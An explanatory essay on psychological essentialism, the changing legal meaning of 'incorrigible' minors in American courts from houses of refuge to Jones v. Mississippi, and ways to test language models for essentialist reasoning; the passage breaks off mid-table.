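# Do language models treat people and groups as having fixed natures?

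## What does it mean to treat someone as having a fixed nature?

Psychological essentialism is the intuitive belief that a category or a person has an underlying nature that makes it what it is and causes its visible traits. Susan Gelman's *Psychological essentialism in children* (2004) reports that preschool children typically expect a newborn kangaroo that goes to live with goats to grow up good at hopping, even if it never sees another kangaroo. People reason about one another in much the same way. For example, five-year-olds predict that a child who grows up with adoptive parents will speak the language of the birth parents, even though the child has never heard them. Psychologists call this belief social essentialism when it concerns human groups such as genders, races or nations.

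Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a great deal about people, from job references to advice on a difficult teenager. Few studies have directly tested whether they treat people as having fixed natures, and a good test depends on knowing what belief in a fixed nature consists of.

The psychologist Gordon Allport used the word "essentialism" in a 1954 discussion of prejudice, but the modern theory dates from a chapter by Medin and Ortony (1989), *Psychological essentialism*. Psychologists at the time commonly treated a concept as a bundle of easily noticed features, so that "tiger" meant large, striped and fierce. Medin and Ortony proposed that people rank features by depth and believe that the deep ones produce the surface ones, as Ahn, Kalish and colleagues (2001) restate the idea in *Why essences are essential in the psychology of concepts*.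 For example, people believe that a single hidden cause gives the tiger both its stripes and its temper, even if they don't know what that cause is. Medin and Ortony called this unknown cause a placeholder, and Rakoczy and Cacchione, in their encyclopedia entry *Essentialism*, point out that most people leave the details to zoologists. Gelman found the same belief in young children who had not started formal schooling and knew nothing of genes, which counts against the suggestion that essentialism is a by-product of modern science.

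Some philosophers doubt that people have an essence in mind. Strevens argued in 2000 that people need only believe that something about being a tiger causes stripes, and need not have an opinion about what it is. Ahn and colleagues replied that even small children have opinions about it. Four-year-olds who heard about a seed that came out of an apple and went into a pot of flowers expected it to grow into an apple tree, though nobody had told them what kind of seed it was. Adults prefer categories in which a single cause explains all the features over categories in which each feature has a separate cause.

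### The parts of the belief

Gelman, in *Childhood Essentialism* (2025), sets out five published lists of the components of essentialism. The shortest has four items and the longest eleven, so there is no agreed inventory. Six ideas recur, and most of them are easiest to see in what children say:

- Inborn origin. Four-year-olds who learn that a newborn is a girl infer that she will later enjoy dolls, however she grows up.
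- Immutability. A raccoon that someone has shaved and painted to look like a skunk is still a raccoon.
- Sharp boundaries. A cat and a dog cannot be the same kind of animal, even if a whole foreign community thinks they are.
- A hidden cause. A dog without its insides could no longer bark.
- Likeness of members. One child in Gelman's studies granted that snakes differ a little, then added: "Inside they're the same."
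- Power to predict new traits. Children who learn one new fact about a flamingo and another about a bat expect a blackbird to share the flamingo's, even when the blackbird looks more like the bat.

People can hold some of these beliefs without the others. Gelman observes that people essentialize "adolescent", although everyone leaves that category in a few years. They also essentialize gold, which is not born at all. Six- to eight-year-olds who learn that a characteristic is inborn do not infer that it cannot change. An answer that treats a trait as inborn is therefore weak evidence about the other five beliefs, whether it comes from a person or a language model.

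### Two ways to essentialize a group

Haslam, Rothschild and Ernst (2000), in *Essentialist beliefs about social categories*, tested how the parts of essentialism fit together for human groups. Their participants rated 40 social categories on nine elements of essentialism, including how sharp a category's boundary is, whether members can leave it, how long it has existed, how alike its members are and how much membership reveals about a person. The ratings fell into two independent dimensions. If essentialism were a single attitude, a category that scored high on one element would tend to score high on the rest.

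Naturalness is the degree to which people see a category as inborn, sharply bounded and unchangeable. Entitativity is the degree to which they see a group as a unified thing whose members are alike underneath. *Lay Theories of Essentialism* (Demoulin, Leyens and Yzerbyt, 2006) summarizes research in which gender, race and ethnicity scored as natural, while sexual orientation, religion and politics scored as entitative.

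A category can score high on one dimension and low on the other because they measure different things. Naturalness concerns how a person comes to belong to a category and whether they can leave it. Entitativity concerns how much one learns about a person from knowing that they belong to it. Most people think of "woman" as a category one is born into, but it includes half of humanity, and knowing that a stranger is a woman reveals little about her opinions or habits. Anyone can join a far-right party and leave it the next year, but people feel they know a good deal about someone who has joined.

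Demoulin and colleagues turned this idea into a hypothesis about choice. Thirty Belgian psychology students rated 24 groups on seven-point scales. Half of the groups were ones people cannot choose, such as women or old people, and half were ones people join, such as Catholics or students. The average ratings were as follows.

| Type of group | Naturalness | Entitativity | Underlying reality |
|---|---|---|---|
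| Membership forced | 5.44 | 3.66 | 3.88 |
| Membership chosen | 3.76 | 4.34 | 3.85 |

The last column shows how far the students thought that members of a group are basically the same beneath the surface, and forced and chosen groups scored about equally. Naturalness and entitativity each predicted this score when the other was held constant. A second study, with 73 volunteers and 12 groups, found the same crossing pattern. It again found no reliable gap in essentialism between forced and chosen groups, though with only 12 groups it could easily have missed a modest one. The samples were small, and choice can't fully explain the results, because many people think sexual orientation is not a choice, yet it was among the entitative categories in 2000. Even so, people can attribute an essence to a group without thinking that anyone is born into it, and a test with questions only about birth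 and biology will miss those cases.

Haslam and colleagues also found that the more entitative a category seemed, the lower its social standing, especially among categories that people saw as natural. Naturalness and entitativity were independent across the 40 categories, but particular groups could still score high on both. Essentialism as a whole was not consistently associated with prejudice, and they concluded that essentialism is not a single syndrome.

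### Fixed natures in individuals

People attribute fixed natures to individuals as well as to kinds, and a separate line of research studies this. Dweck, Chiu and Hong (1995), in *Implicit Theories and Their Role in Judgments and Reactions*, distinguish an entity theory, the belief that a person's traits are fixed, from an incremental theory, the belief that they can be developed. If a man steals bread from a bakery, someone with an entity theory of moral character tends to conclude that he is dishonest. Someone with an incremental theory is more likely to ask what he needed or wanted, and may conclude that he was desperate. People with an entity theory also lean towards giving wrongdoers the punishment they deserve, while people with an incremental theory lean towards educating or reforming them.

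The questionnaire behind these findings has three statements for each domain, among them "You can learn new things, but you can't really change your basic intelligence." Respondents mark their agreement from 1 (strongly agree) to 6 (strongly disagree). Those who average 3.0 or below are classed as entity theorists, and those who average 4.0 or above as incremental theorists. About 15 per cent of people fall between, and the rest split roughly evenly. Beliefs about different domains are independent, so a person may believe that intelligence is fixed but honesty can be learned. Dweck and colleagues decline to call either theory correct and treat both as ways of making sense of people, each with benefits and drawbacks.

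An entity theory is narrower than essentialism. The statements concern only whether a trait can change, not where it came from. Someone who believes that neglect made a boy cruel by the age of six, and that he will always be cruel, holds an entity theory without believing that his cruelty is inborn.

The belief that badness is inborn goes further. *Moral Essentialism and Generosity Among Children and Adults* (Heiphetz, 2019) illustrates it with the 1956 film *The Bad Seed*, in which a woman learns that she was adopted and is the biological child of a serial killer. She fears that her daughter, who has drowned a classmate, inherited the killer's badness. *The Development and Consequences of Moral Essentialism* (Heiphetz, 2020) reviews an experiment in which schoolchildren heard about a baby born to one mother and raised by another, and predicted that the child would have the birth mother's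 moral character.

In the 2019 studies, both adults and children aged five to eight saw goodness as more inborn and lasting than badness. But adults in the same studies gave less to a person whose badness was described in essentialist terms than to one whose badness was not. The gap remained even when both people were described as permanently bad, so permanence alone cannot explain it. The idea that the badness comes from within seems to have some effect of its own. Courts faced a practical version of this question when they had to decide whether a young offender was incorrigible.

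### What essentialism is not

Three sorts of statement are easy to confuse with essentialism, and a study that fails to separate them will find it everywhere.

A stereotype attributes a trait to a group, while essentialism also explains the trait as part of the group's deeper nature. Someone who believes that librarians are quiet might think the library makes them so, whereas an essentialist would believe that librarians are born quiet and would be quiet in any job. People can also essentialize a group without stereotyping it. Gelman gives the example of a child who is sure that deep, invisible differences separate males from females but has no idea what they are.

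A true statistical difference between groups does not show that they have different natures. Most firefighters in the United States have been men. Someone could explain this by saying that firefighting is in men's nature and not in women's, but the count supports that explanation no more than it supports explanations based on hiring, training or custom. Gelman makes a similar point about tigers. Most tigers are striped, ferocious and large, but these properties are not an essence, because they do not cause anything else about tigers. Inferring a nature from a count is still tempting, and it can lead to false beliefs. In one survey, most Americans agreed that two people of the same race will always be more alike genetically than two people of different races, which is false.

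The hardest case is a well-founded claim that a trait is stable or heritable. "Genetic differences account for much of the variation in height among adults who grew up well fed" is such a claim, while "He comes from short people, so better food would have made no difference to him" is essentialist. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population, under that population's conditions, that is associated with genetic differences. It doesn't explain why one particular person is short or show that a change in conditions would have no effect. The second sentence claims both that the man's ancestry explains his height and that better food would not have changed it. Similarly, evidence that a trait usually lasts supports a forecast with a margin of error, but it doesn't show that a particular person cannot change.

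Claims that a trait is inborn and lasting are sometimes correct, as they usually are for red-green colour blindness. Scoring texts by counting words such as "born" and "always" would group a correct remark about colour blindness with the claim that some child was born bad. The two claims differ in the evidence behind them and in whether they go beyond that evidence.

### What "reasoning" means for a language model

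A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers build one in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they run it over an enormous body of writing, including web pages, books and computer code. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make that word a little more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is a poor assistant because it may continue a question with more questions. In the second stage, developers train it to follow instructions. They start with examples of requests with good answers. Then they have the model produce its own answers, which people or other programs score, and adjust it towards the answers that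 score well. Developers also train many recent models at this stage to write out intermediate steps before answering.

A model could pick up essentialist patterns in either pretraining or tuning. Pretraining text contains many generics, which are general statements about a kind, such as "boys like trucks". Tuning might remove what the model learned from them, or it might only teach the model to answer carefully when asked for its opinion about boys.

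Strevens and his critics could argue over what children have in mind when they predict an apple tree, but with a model it is safer to start from what anyone can observe. Saying that a model "reasons" about people in an essentialist way describes patterns in its outputs: the continuations it makes probable, the choices it gives and the explanations it states. "Essentialist output" is text or a choice that treats a trait as inborn, fixed or shared by a whole group, and the term implies nothing about what the model believes. Explanations are treated as outputs because they may not describe how the model reached its answer. For example, a model may write that it judged a boy by his circumstances, yet give a different verdict when only his nationality changes.

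## What happened when the law called minors incorrigible?

American law has called children incorrigible for nearly two centuries, but the word's meaning has changed. In nineteenth-century statutes, an incorrigible child was one who would not obey. In the Supreme Court's sentencing cases of this century, a "permanently incorrigible" offender is one who can never reform. In both periods, officials decided what sort of person a child was from a few facts, as participants in essentialism experiments do in a laboratory.

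### Houses of refuge

The reformers who built the first American institutions for disobedient children believed the children could be reformed. Garlock (1979), in *"Wayward" Children and the Law, 1820-1900*, follows the historian David Rothman in contrasting these reformers with the colonists, who blamed crime on natural human depravity and did not expect to reform anyone. In 1646 Massachusetts made stubbornness and rebellion in a son of sixteen or over punishable by death, but apparently never carried out the penalty. By the 1820s reformers in New York and Philadelphia blamed taverns, gambling dens and drunken parents for turning poor children into criminals, and they proposed to remove the children before that happened. The managers of their houses of refuge could keep a child until adulthood, but released him sooner if they thought he had reformed.

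This theory was mostly, but not entirely, about surroundings. Bradford Peirce, who ran a Massachusetts school for girls, wrote that "poor blood", along with poverty and low moral culture, predisposed immigrants' children to crime. A New York diarist who met a group of ragged girls on Broadway in 1851 thought he could see "thief written in their cunning eyes".

Few of the children had faced a criminal court. In 1825 that court sent ten children to the New York house for larceny, while police magistrates and almshouse officials sent 63 for stealing, vagrancy or running away from the almshouse. The next year the court sent 36, and the magistrates and officials sent 181. Some of the magistrates' cases involved theft, but the records don't show how many, or whether anyone proved it. The published case histories give a better idea of what could get a child sent there. One boy had idled in the streets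 for six months after a sea voyage and had once taken a copper kettle and some old iron from his mother. Another had climbed into the cabin of a steamboat with his friends. The girls' histories focus on sex. One twelve-year-old was there for staying out with boys of fourteen and fifteen and behaving badly in the street.

The managers in Philadelphia defended this openly. They wrote that their inquiry was "not necessarily into the guilt or innocence of the subject". They looked at a child's "criminal tendency", means of support and family, and considered it reason enough to take him in if he would in all probability become a criminal.

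In 1831 a Philadelphia court considered the case of Lewis Joseph, a fourteen-year-old from a prosperous home. His father had committed him as a vagrant for staying away a day or two at a time, and had then apparently regretted it. The court held that a somewhat ungovernable boy with comfortable parents was not a vagrant, and that the legislature had never meant the house of refuge for merely disobedient children. In 1835 the legislature extended the law to such children, letting a parent commit a child whose "incorrigible or vicious conduct" had put him or her beyond the parent's control.

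Mary Ann Crouse's mother used the new law in 1838 to have her confined in a house of refuge. The complaint repeated the words of the statute and recorded nothing the girl had done. Her father asked the Pennsylvania Supreme Court to free her because she had never had a jury trial. The court replied that the refuge was "not a prison, but a school", so she was not being punished and did not need a jury. It said that if parents were unable to educate a child, the state could take over as parens patriae, the common guardian of the community. English judges had used that doctrine mainly to settle the guardianship and property of wealthy children. The Pennsylvania court used it to justify confining poor ones, and its short opinion became the leading authority across the country.

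The court also wrote that it had saved the girl from "a course which must have ended in confirmed depravity", and that releasing her would be an act of extreme cruelty. But no one could have tested its prediction of depravity without releasing her.

Garlock notes that "incorrigible" had another use in the same period. An 1847 Massachusetts law let the trustees of the state reform school send a boy to jail or the state prison if they found him incorrigible, meaning that he would not follow the school's rules. This is closer to the modern sense of the word, since the trustees had tried to correct him. Parents and magistrates who called a child incorrigible before he entered an institution were saying only that he needed correcting.

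### The juvenile court

Illinois set up the first separate juvenile court in 1899, and by 1925 all but two states had them, according to *Juvenile Court Statutes*, a law review note from the 1970s. *Left Behind* (Kim, 2010) says the new courts assumed that children are less developed than adults, so they are less to blame and easier to change. Hearings were informal because the aim was treatment, and children had few of the rights of adult defendants. Julian Mack, a judge, wrote in 1909 that the court's task was to ask about a boy, "What is he, how has he become what he is", rather than to decide whether he had done some particular thing, and then to work out how to keep him from getting worse.

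Mack wanted to know both what a boy is, which invites an answer about his nature, and how he became so, which invites one about his parents, his school and his street. The statutes, however, mostly described the child. The original Illinois act covered only children who broke a law or an ordinance, but McNulty (1972) reports in *The Right To Be Left Alone* that the legislature added incorrigible children at its next session, and idlers and wanderers in 1905. In Arkansas a "delinquent child" could be one who broke a state law, was incorrigible, habitually wandered about railway yards or smoked cigarettes near a schoolhouse. Under the Mississippi statute a child became incorrigible "by reason of being habitually wayward or habitually disobedient", so the word sounded like an explanation of the disobedience but only restated it.

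Courts justified their power over such children with what Kim calls an escalation theory, which holds that truancy and defiance lead to serious crime unless someone steps in early. Many adult criminals must have played truant as children, but so did many adults who never committed a crime, and juvenile court judges could not tell which truants would become criminals.

New York had a law for older teenagers too. A court could declare a person between 16 and 21 a "wayward minor" for disobeying parents or leaving home, if the person was also "morally depraved" or "in danger of becoming morally depraved". Time's *Wayward Winners* dates this law to 1923 and estimates that it put thousands of young people who had committed no crime into prison with adults who had. In the summer of 1923, a Black seventeen-year-old missed her curfew at a Fourth of July party and stayed out until morning because she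 was afraid of her father. Hicks (2003) calls her Gail Lewis in *In Danger of Becoming Morally Depraved*. Her parents took the one night as a sign of how she would behave in future.

Three young women eventually got the law struck down. One of them, Esther Gesicki, had gone to a foster home when her mother entered a state mental institution. When her mother was released, a social worker would not let Esther rejoin her, so Esther ran away, and the state later locked her up. Officials' allegations against the three women were pregnancy outside marriage, promiscuity, suspected drug use and truancy. The state argued that these were clear cases of moral depravity.

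Three federal judges disagreed in *Gesicki v. Oswald* (1971), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. They found the words hopelessly vague, remarking that philosophers and theologians had worked on morality for centuries without much progress towards a common understanding. But the core problem, they thought, was that "morally depraved" refers to a condition rather than to conduct. The Supreme Court had held in 1962 that a state may not imprison people for a condition, in that case addiction to narcotics. New York answered that it was acting as parens patriae and giving treatment. The judges pointed out that wayward minors served up to three years in adult prisons and that nothing in the statute required treatment. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1972.

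The objection to punishing a condition applies well beyond this statute. A person accused of an act can show that she was somewhere else, but it is hard to imagine what evidence Gesicki could have offered, especially from inside a prison, to show that she was not in danger of becoming depraved.

### Which children got the label

The evidence here is better for sex than for race. New York created the category of "persons in need of supervision" in 1962, and it came to include boys under 16 but girls under 18. Garlock cites a study of two New York counties in which girls accounted for 57 per cent of the petitions in one year, and for all of those alleging prostitution, promiscuity, cohabiting or "general sex innuendo". The extra two years of eligibility may explain some of the 57 per cent, but not why none of the sexual allegations were against boys.

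Historians have individual cases that bear on race, but no rates comparing how officials treated Black and white girls. Hicks studies working-class Black families in New York who used or faced the wayward minor laws between 1917 and 1928. The historian Anya Jabour describes how staff at Bedford, the women's reformatory where the state later held Gesicki, classed working-class, Black and immigrant women of the Progressive era as mentally and morally inferior. Both accounts make it likely that officials judged some girls' natures partly by their group, but neither shows how often white girls who did the same things were sent home.

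### A separate category for disobedience

In the 1960s several states began to treat disobedient children separately from those who had broken the criminal law. Truancy, running away and defying one's parents became "status offences", conduct that is unlawful only for minors. The reform went badly at first. New York's drafters wanted to keep these children out of the training schools that held delinquents, but the legislature did not pay for anywhere else to put them. The following year it let judges use the training schools as a temporary measure, and in 1968 it made that permission permanent.

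Illinois judges found a different way to send status offenders to the state's youth prisons. The state's 1965 act barred courts from doing so directly but allowed probation. If the child then ran away again or skipped school, the court treated this as a breach of its own order, and a child who breached a court order was a delinquent. In 1970 and 1971 the Illinois Supreme Court approved the method in the cases of two girls, Cynthia Presley and Elvira Sekeres, both from homes in turmoil. It insisted that Sekeres was a delinquent for violating the order and not for running away, although she had violated it by running away. A Colorado court reached the opposite conclusion under a nearly identical statute, and Illinois legislators later closed the loophole. In 1974 Congress made federal juvenile justice grants conditional on states no longer locking up status offenders, but in 1980 it added a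 similar exception for those who disobeyed a court order.

McNulty objected that the courts in the Illinois cases imposed sanctions only on the girls, not on the adults who had failed them. The courts kept sending each girl back to the situation she had fled, and when she ran away again, they treated it as further evidence that she was incorrigible. Someone who already believes a child is incorrigible will see almost anything she does next as confirmation.

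Prosecutors also had a procedural reason to prefer the vaguer label. In 1967 the Supreme Court gave children accused of delinquency many of the rights of adult defendants. Garlock describes how prosecutors could avoid those rights by alleging waywardness instead and using the suspected crime only as evidence that the child needed supervision.

US courts still handle status offence cases. *Juvenile Court Statistics 2022*, from the US Justice Department's juvenile justice office (OJJDP), estimates that courts handled 62,200 formal status offence cases that year, along with 549,500 delinquency cases. Michigan still has a provision for minors who are "repeatedly disobedient to the reasonable and lawful commands" of a parent or guardian, which the Michigan Courts guide for judges, *Jurisdiction Over Status Offenders*, lists under "Incorrigibles". The court must also find clear and convincing evidence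 that the child needs services only a court can arrange. In a 1997 case, the disobedience consisted of smoking marijuana, bringing a bow and arrow to school and shoplifting.

This law is fairly mild in practice. Van Buren County, in south-west Michigan, tells parents to try counselling before they ask for a petition, and says the court generally doesn't place a child in detention for incorrigibility. The statute doesn't mention the child's nature, and a child who starts obeying is no longer incorrigible. Michigan law also still contains the phrase "in danger of becoming morally depraved", in a clause about disobedient 17-year-olds, but according to the judges' guide, courts rarely, if ever, use it.

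### The superpredator forecast

In the 1990s the idea that some children were beyond correction returned as a forecast about a generation. In 1995 the political scientist James Q. Wilson predicted that the United States would have a million more people aged 14 to 17 by the end of the decade. Half would be male, and he expected 6 per cent of those boys to become frequent, repeat offenders, adding 30,000 young muggers, killers and thieves. John DiIulio, then at Princeton, repeated the calculation in a magazine article that year and called the coming offenders "super-predators". During the 1990s nearly every state made it easier to try teenagers as adults.

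The 6 per cent came from a study of boys born in Philadelphia in 1945. Applying it to boys born in the 1980s means assuming that a fixed share of boys become dangerous regardless of changes in guns, drugs, jobs and policing. The number of teenage boys grew as predicted, but juvenile arrests for murder fell by more than half between 1993 and 2000. In 2012 DiIulio and a group of criminologists acknowledged in a brief to the Supreme Court that the forecast had been wrong. Its failure shows how badly a prediction can go wrong when forecasters treat a rate measured under one set of conditions as a fact about what boys are like, though it doesn't prove that every young offender can reform.

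### From disobedient to beyond change

That brief concerned life without parole, a sentence that keeps a person in prison until death with no hearing to consider release. Between 2005 and 2021, the U.S. Supreme Court limited the harshest punishments for people who were under 18 at the time of the crime, and its rulings gave "incorrigible" its present meaning. The Court's opinion in *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021) reviews the whole series of rulings.

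| Decision | Effect on sentences for minors | Position on incorrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) | Bans the death penalty | Even expert psychologists struggle to tell passing immaturity from "irreparable corruption" |
| *Graham v. Florida* (2010) | Bans life without parole for crimes other than homicide | A state may not decide at the outset that such an offender will never be fit for release |
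| *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) | Bans mandatory life without parole for homicide | Judges must be free to weigh youth; the offender beyond repair is rare |
| *Montgomery v. Louisiana* (2016) | Extends *Miller* to people already serving the sentence | Only the permanently incorrigible may receive it, but no formal finding is necessary |
| *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021) | Leaves the earlier limits in place | A judge need not find permanent incorrigibility, even by implication |

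The justices introduced the idea of permanent incorrigibility to protect minors. They reasoned that if only the permanently incorrigible may be sentenced to die in prison, and hardly any teenager is permanently incorrigible, then hardly any teenager should get that sentence. But in doing so they accepted that a few such teenagers exist and that a judge might be able to identify them. Their reasoning also has an essentialist structure. In *Miller*, they describe the rare juvenile "whose crime reflects irreparable corruption", as though the corruption were a hidden property of the person and the crime its visible sign.

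Brett Jones killed his grandfather in Mississippi in August 2004, 23 days after turning 15. The grandfather had discovered that Jones's girlfriend was staying in the house. An argument in the kitchen turned into a fight, and Jones stabbed him eight times. State law required life without parole. After *Miller*, a judge held a new hearing, acknowledged that he could now impose a lesser sentence, and sentenced Jones to life without parole again. He did not address whether Jones was permanently incorrigible, and Jones argued that the judge had to.

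Justice Kavanaugh, for a majority of five, thought *Montgomery* had already settled the question by stating that a finding about a child's incorrigibility "is not required". Jones compared incorrigibility to sanity, which a prisoner must have before a state can execute him. Kavanaugh replied that *Miller* had identified no state that treated incorrigibility that way, and that even experts have difficulty recognizing it. He also thought the finding unnecessary, because a judge who is free to consider a defendant's youth, and who has just heard a defence lawyer argue the point, can hardly avoid considering it. He took no position on whether Jones deserved his sentence, and he left states free to require a finding or to abolish the sentence.

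Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, quoted the rest of the passage from *Montgomery*: the lack of a formal finding does not permit states to impose life without parole on a child whose crime reflects passing immaturity. She wanted judges to decide in some form, without requiring special words, which sort of child they had before them. Justice Thomas voted with the majority on the result but agreed with her that if the Constitution exempts a class of offenders, someone has to determine whether Jones belongs to it. He resolved this by openly rejecting *Montgomery*.

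It is hard to read the two halves of that *Montgomery* passage together without some sympathy for Thomas. The practical disagreement is easier to assess. Kavanaugh noted that new hearings in Mississippi had cut life-without-parole sentences for minors by about 75 per cent, which he took as proof that discretion makes the sentence rare. Sotomayor's point that more than a quarter of those hearings had ended in the same sentence as before describes roughly the same result. Her comparison with Pennsylvania was better evidence. Pennsylvania presumes that a minor is not permanently incorrigible and makes the prosecution prove otherwise beyond reasonable doubt, and fewer than 2 per cent of new hearings there ended in life without parole. In Louisiana, which requires judges only to consider youth, 57 per cent of eligible minors had received the sentence since *Miller*.

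The burden of proof may not explain the whole gap, since states also differ in their prosecutors and in the crimes their courts hear. Still, if judges were detecting a real property of teenagers, we would not expect it to be more than ten times as common in Mississippi as in Pennsylvania.

The dissent cites figures on race from the Campaign for the Fair Sentencing of Youth, an advocacy group. Of the minors sentenced to life without parole before *Miller*, 61 per cent were Black, compared with 72 per cent of those sentenced afterwards. The share rose after *Miller* replaced an automatic sentence with individual judgement about each young person. These figures do not show how judges treated Black and white defendants with similar records, because the mix of cases may also have changed.

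By the time of *Jones*, twenty states and the District of Columbia had banned life without parole for minors. Some state courts have since limited the sentence for young adults too. Michigan's Supreme Court, relying on the state constitution, ended mandatory life without parole for 18-year-olds in 2022 and for 19- and 20-year-olds in April 2025.

### How good was the prediction?

Sentencing a teenager to life without parole implies a forecast that he will never be safe to release. *Montgomery* led to the release of many people who had expected to die in prison, which made it possible to check some of those forecasts. Tarika Daftary-Kapur and Tina Zottoli, psychologists at Montclair State University, followed 174 of them in Philadelphia and reported the results in 2020. After an average of 21 months, police had rearrested six. Courts had convicted two, or about 1 per cent, one of contempt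 and one of robbery.

Several things limit what we can conclude from that number. A parole board had judged these people fit for release, so they were presumably less likely to reoffend than those it kept in prison. After decades in prison they were middle-aged, and middle-aged people commit few crimes wherever they have been living. Twenty-one months is also a short time. And because Pennsylvania's sentence had been mandatory, no judge had found these particular teenagers incorrigible. The result is strong evidence against the old rule that all of them should die in prison. It is much weaker evidence about the small group whom judges have since singled out for the same sentence, and nobody will learn how that group would have behaved after release, because the sentence keeps them in prison.

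Jones could offer only his conduct in prison. In more than five years he had committed two disciplinary infractions and earned a high-school equivalency certificate, and his unit manager had come to think of him almost as a son. His grandmother, the victim's widow, testified for him, and the state called no witnesses in reply.

The evidence about Jones's childhood is harder to interpret. His stepfather beat him with belts and a paddle. He had begun cutting himself at 11 or 12, and he lost access to his psychiatric medication when he moved to Mississippi, less than two months before the killing. Sotomayor presented all this as a reason to blame him less, and she added that adversity of this kind is a strong predictor of violence. A prosecutor could use the same point to argue that Jones would be violent again. Believing that a boy was born cruel can likewise support either a shorter or a longer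 sentence. It implies that he could not help what he did, which seems to call for mercy, but also that he will do it again, which seems to call for a longer sentence. In Heiphetz's experiments, adults were less generous towards a person whose badness they had heard described in essentialist terms, but generosity is different from sentencing, in which a judge has to weigh blame and danger together.

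### What a test of a model can borrow

Jones asked the Supreme Court only for a chance to appear before a parole board at some point in his life, knowing that it might refuse to release him. A judge who suspects that a 15-year-old will remain dangerous can impose a long sentence with a parole hearing at the end, which will give some indication of whether the judge was right. Life without parole makes little sense as a response to uncertainty about what a teenager will be like at forty, though one can favour it on other grounds, such as retribution or distrust of parole boards.

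The same choice would make a good test for a language model. The model would read a one-page record of a teenager's conduct and choose between a sentence with a later review and an equally long one without it. A model that drops the review because of one act, or a few weeks of disobedience, has judged the teenager's nature on very little evidence and removed the only means of proving that judgment wrong. It could instead predict further trouble and keep the review, so that someone can check the prediction. Some researchers now use models to run simulated juvenile courts, which could vary the child's race, sex and home life while keeping the act the same. These simulations should also include cases like Mary Ann Crouse's, in which the record contains the words "vicious" and "beyond control" but describes no act.

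## How can essentialist reasoning be measured in a model?

A model in a simulated juvenile court might deny a teenager a later review because it treats his character as fixed, or only because most of the court sentences in its training text were harsh. We can't tell which from his case alone. Researchers have more direct tests, most of them adapted from psychology experiments, but each measures only some components of essentialism.

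### Rating scales

The quickest method is to give the model a questionnaire and record the numbers it picks. SPARQtools' *Kind of Person Implicit Theory Scale* (2022) reproduces eight statements by Carol Dweck, four for the view that character is fixed and four against it. One statement is that the kind of person someone is "is something very basic about them", and another is that everyone "can significantly change their basic characteristics". The scale measures only one part of essentialism, the belief that a person's character can't change.

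In people, agreement with fixed-character statements predicts other judgements. Levy, Stroessner and Dweck (1998), in *Stereotype Formation and Endorsement*, found across five experiments that people with an entity theory judged ethnic and occupational groups more stereotypically than people with an incremental theory, and judged unfamiliar groups more extremely. We can't assume the same link in a model. A model could disagree with every such statement and still write job references that treat shyness as permanent, so a researcher has to check whether its score predicts anything else it writes.

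In *Essentialization of Social Categories Across Development in Two Cultures*, Davoodi, Soley and colleagues (2019) showed children in Turkey and the United States two characters from different groups, such as a Muslim and a Christian. They asked whether the two had different brains, whether their blood carried information about their religion, whether they were born with that religion, whether they could change it, and whether it came from their environment. Each "yes" to the brain, blood and birth questions earned one point, as did each "no" to the change and environment questions. "Maybe" earned half a point on any question, so total scores could range from 0 to 5.

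A researcher could put these questions to a model almost unchanged, but the total score can mislead. A model that answered "maybe" every time would score 2.5 for gender, religion and football teams alike, and would look like a moderate essentialist. One that said yes to everything would score 3. The questions also measure naturalness but not entitativity, and Haslam and colleagues found that the two are independent. A model might score near zero for supporters of a far-right party and still treat them all as the same underneath. It is better to report the answers to each question separately and to add questions about how alike a group's members are.

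### Stories about birth and transformation

In a switched-at-birth task, the model responds to a story instead of rating an opinion. A baby of one kind grows up among another kind, and the model predicts which kind it will resemble. The prediction is evidence about whether the model treats traits as inborn. In a transformation task, a thing's looks, insides or behaviour change, and the model decides whether it is still the same kind of thing. This gives evidence about whether the model treats kinds as fixed and as having a hidden cause. In *Teleological properties matter more for categorization*, Rose, Zhang and Gerstenberg list induction as another classic test. The model judges whether a new fact about one thing also holds for others, which is evidence about whether it uses kinds to predict new traits.

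In *You are what you're for*, Zhang, She and colleagues (2023) gave switched-at-birth and transformation stories to two early models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and the open multilingual model BLOOM. In one transformation story, scientists try to turn a chicken into a worm. The result still looks like a chicken, but it no longer produces eggs and only helps to decompose organic matter, as a worm does. The model has to say whether the animal is a chicken or a worm, and its answer depends on whether it gives more weight to looks or function.

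The procedure matters as much as the story. Zhang and colleagues varied whether looks or function came first, turned worms into chickens as well as chickens into worms, and asked for each answer five times, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. They also gave the models older, published stories fifty times each and counted how often a model gave the answer most people had given. That count measures resemblance to people, which isn't always the same as essentialism. One of the older studies described an animal that had changed in both looks and behaviour. Most people call it a new animal, so agreeing with them doesn't show whether a model reasons about essences, and Zhang and colleagues suggest treating that study as a control.

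Animal stories have a further weakness for testing social essentialism. A kangaroo that grows up among goats will still hop, so a model can give the birth-parent answer from knowledge of zoology alone. But a child adopted by Portuguese speakers will grow up speaking Portuguese, whatever her birth parents spoke, so the five-year-olds who predict she will speak her birth parents' language are wrong. An adoption story about language or religion would therefore be a more revealing test than one about animals.

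### Choosing between causes

When a student fails an exam, one can blame the student or the circumstances. Psychologists call the first a dispositional attribution and the second a situational one. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, turned this choice into a test of three models, Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The model reads a short statement, such as "Amina failed her programming class", with four possible explanations: low effort, low ability, a difficult task and bad luck. The researchers vary the person's name and stated nationality, race or religion, and record the probability the model assigns to each explanation. Effort and ability lie inside the person, while difficulty and luck lie outside, and the internal–external differential is the gap between the two pairs:

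d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

A positive d means that the model favours internal explanations. Raj and colleagues calculate it separately for successes and failures, because an internal explanation credits the person for a success but blames them for a failure. They also add a second person to the story, calculate d for the first person again, and subtract the new value from the old one. The difference shows whether adding the second person changes how the model explains the first person's result.

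This score measures whether a model attributes the outcome to the person, but not whether it treats the person as fixed. If the four probabilities add up to 1, d equals twice the internal share minus 1, so it doesn't depend on how the model divides that share between effort and ability. Here are two invented models that explain why a student failed.

| Explanation | Locus | Stability | Model A | Model B |
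|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | Internal | Can change | .60 | .20 |
| Low ability | Internal | Lasting | .20 | .60 |
| Difficult task | External | Lasting | .10 | .10 |
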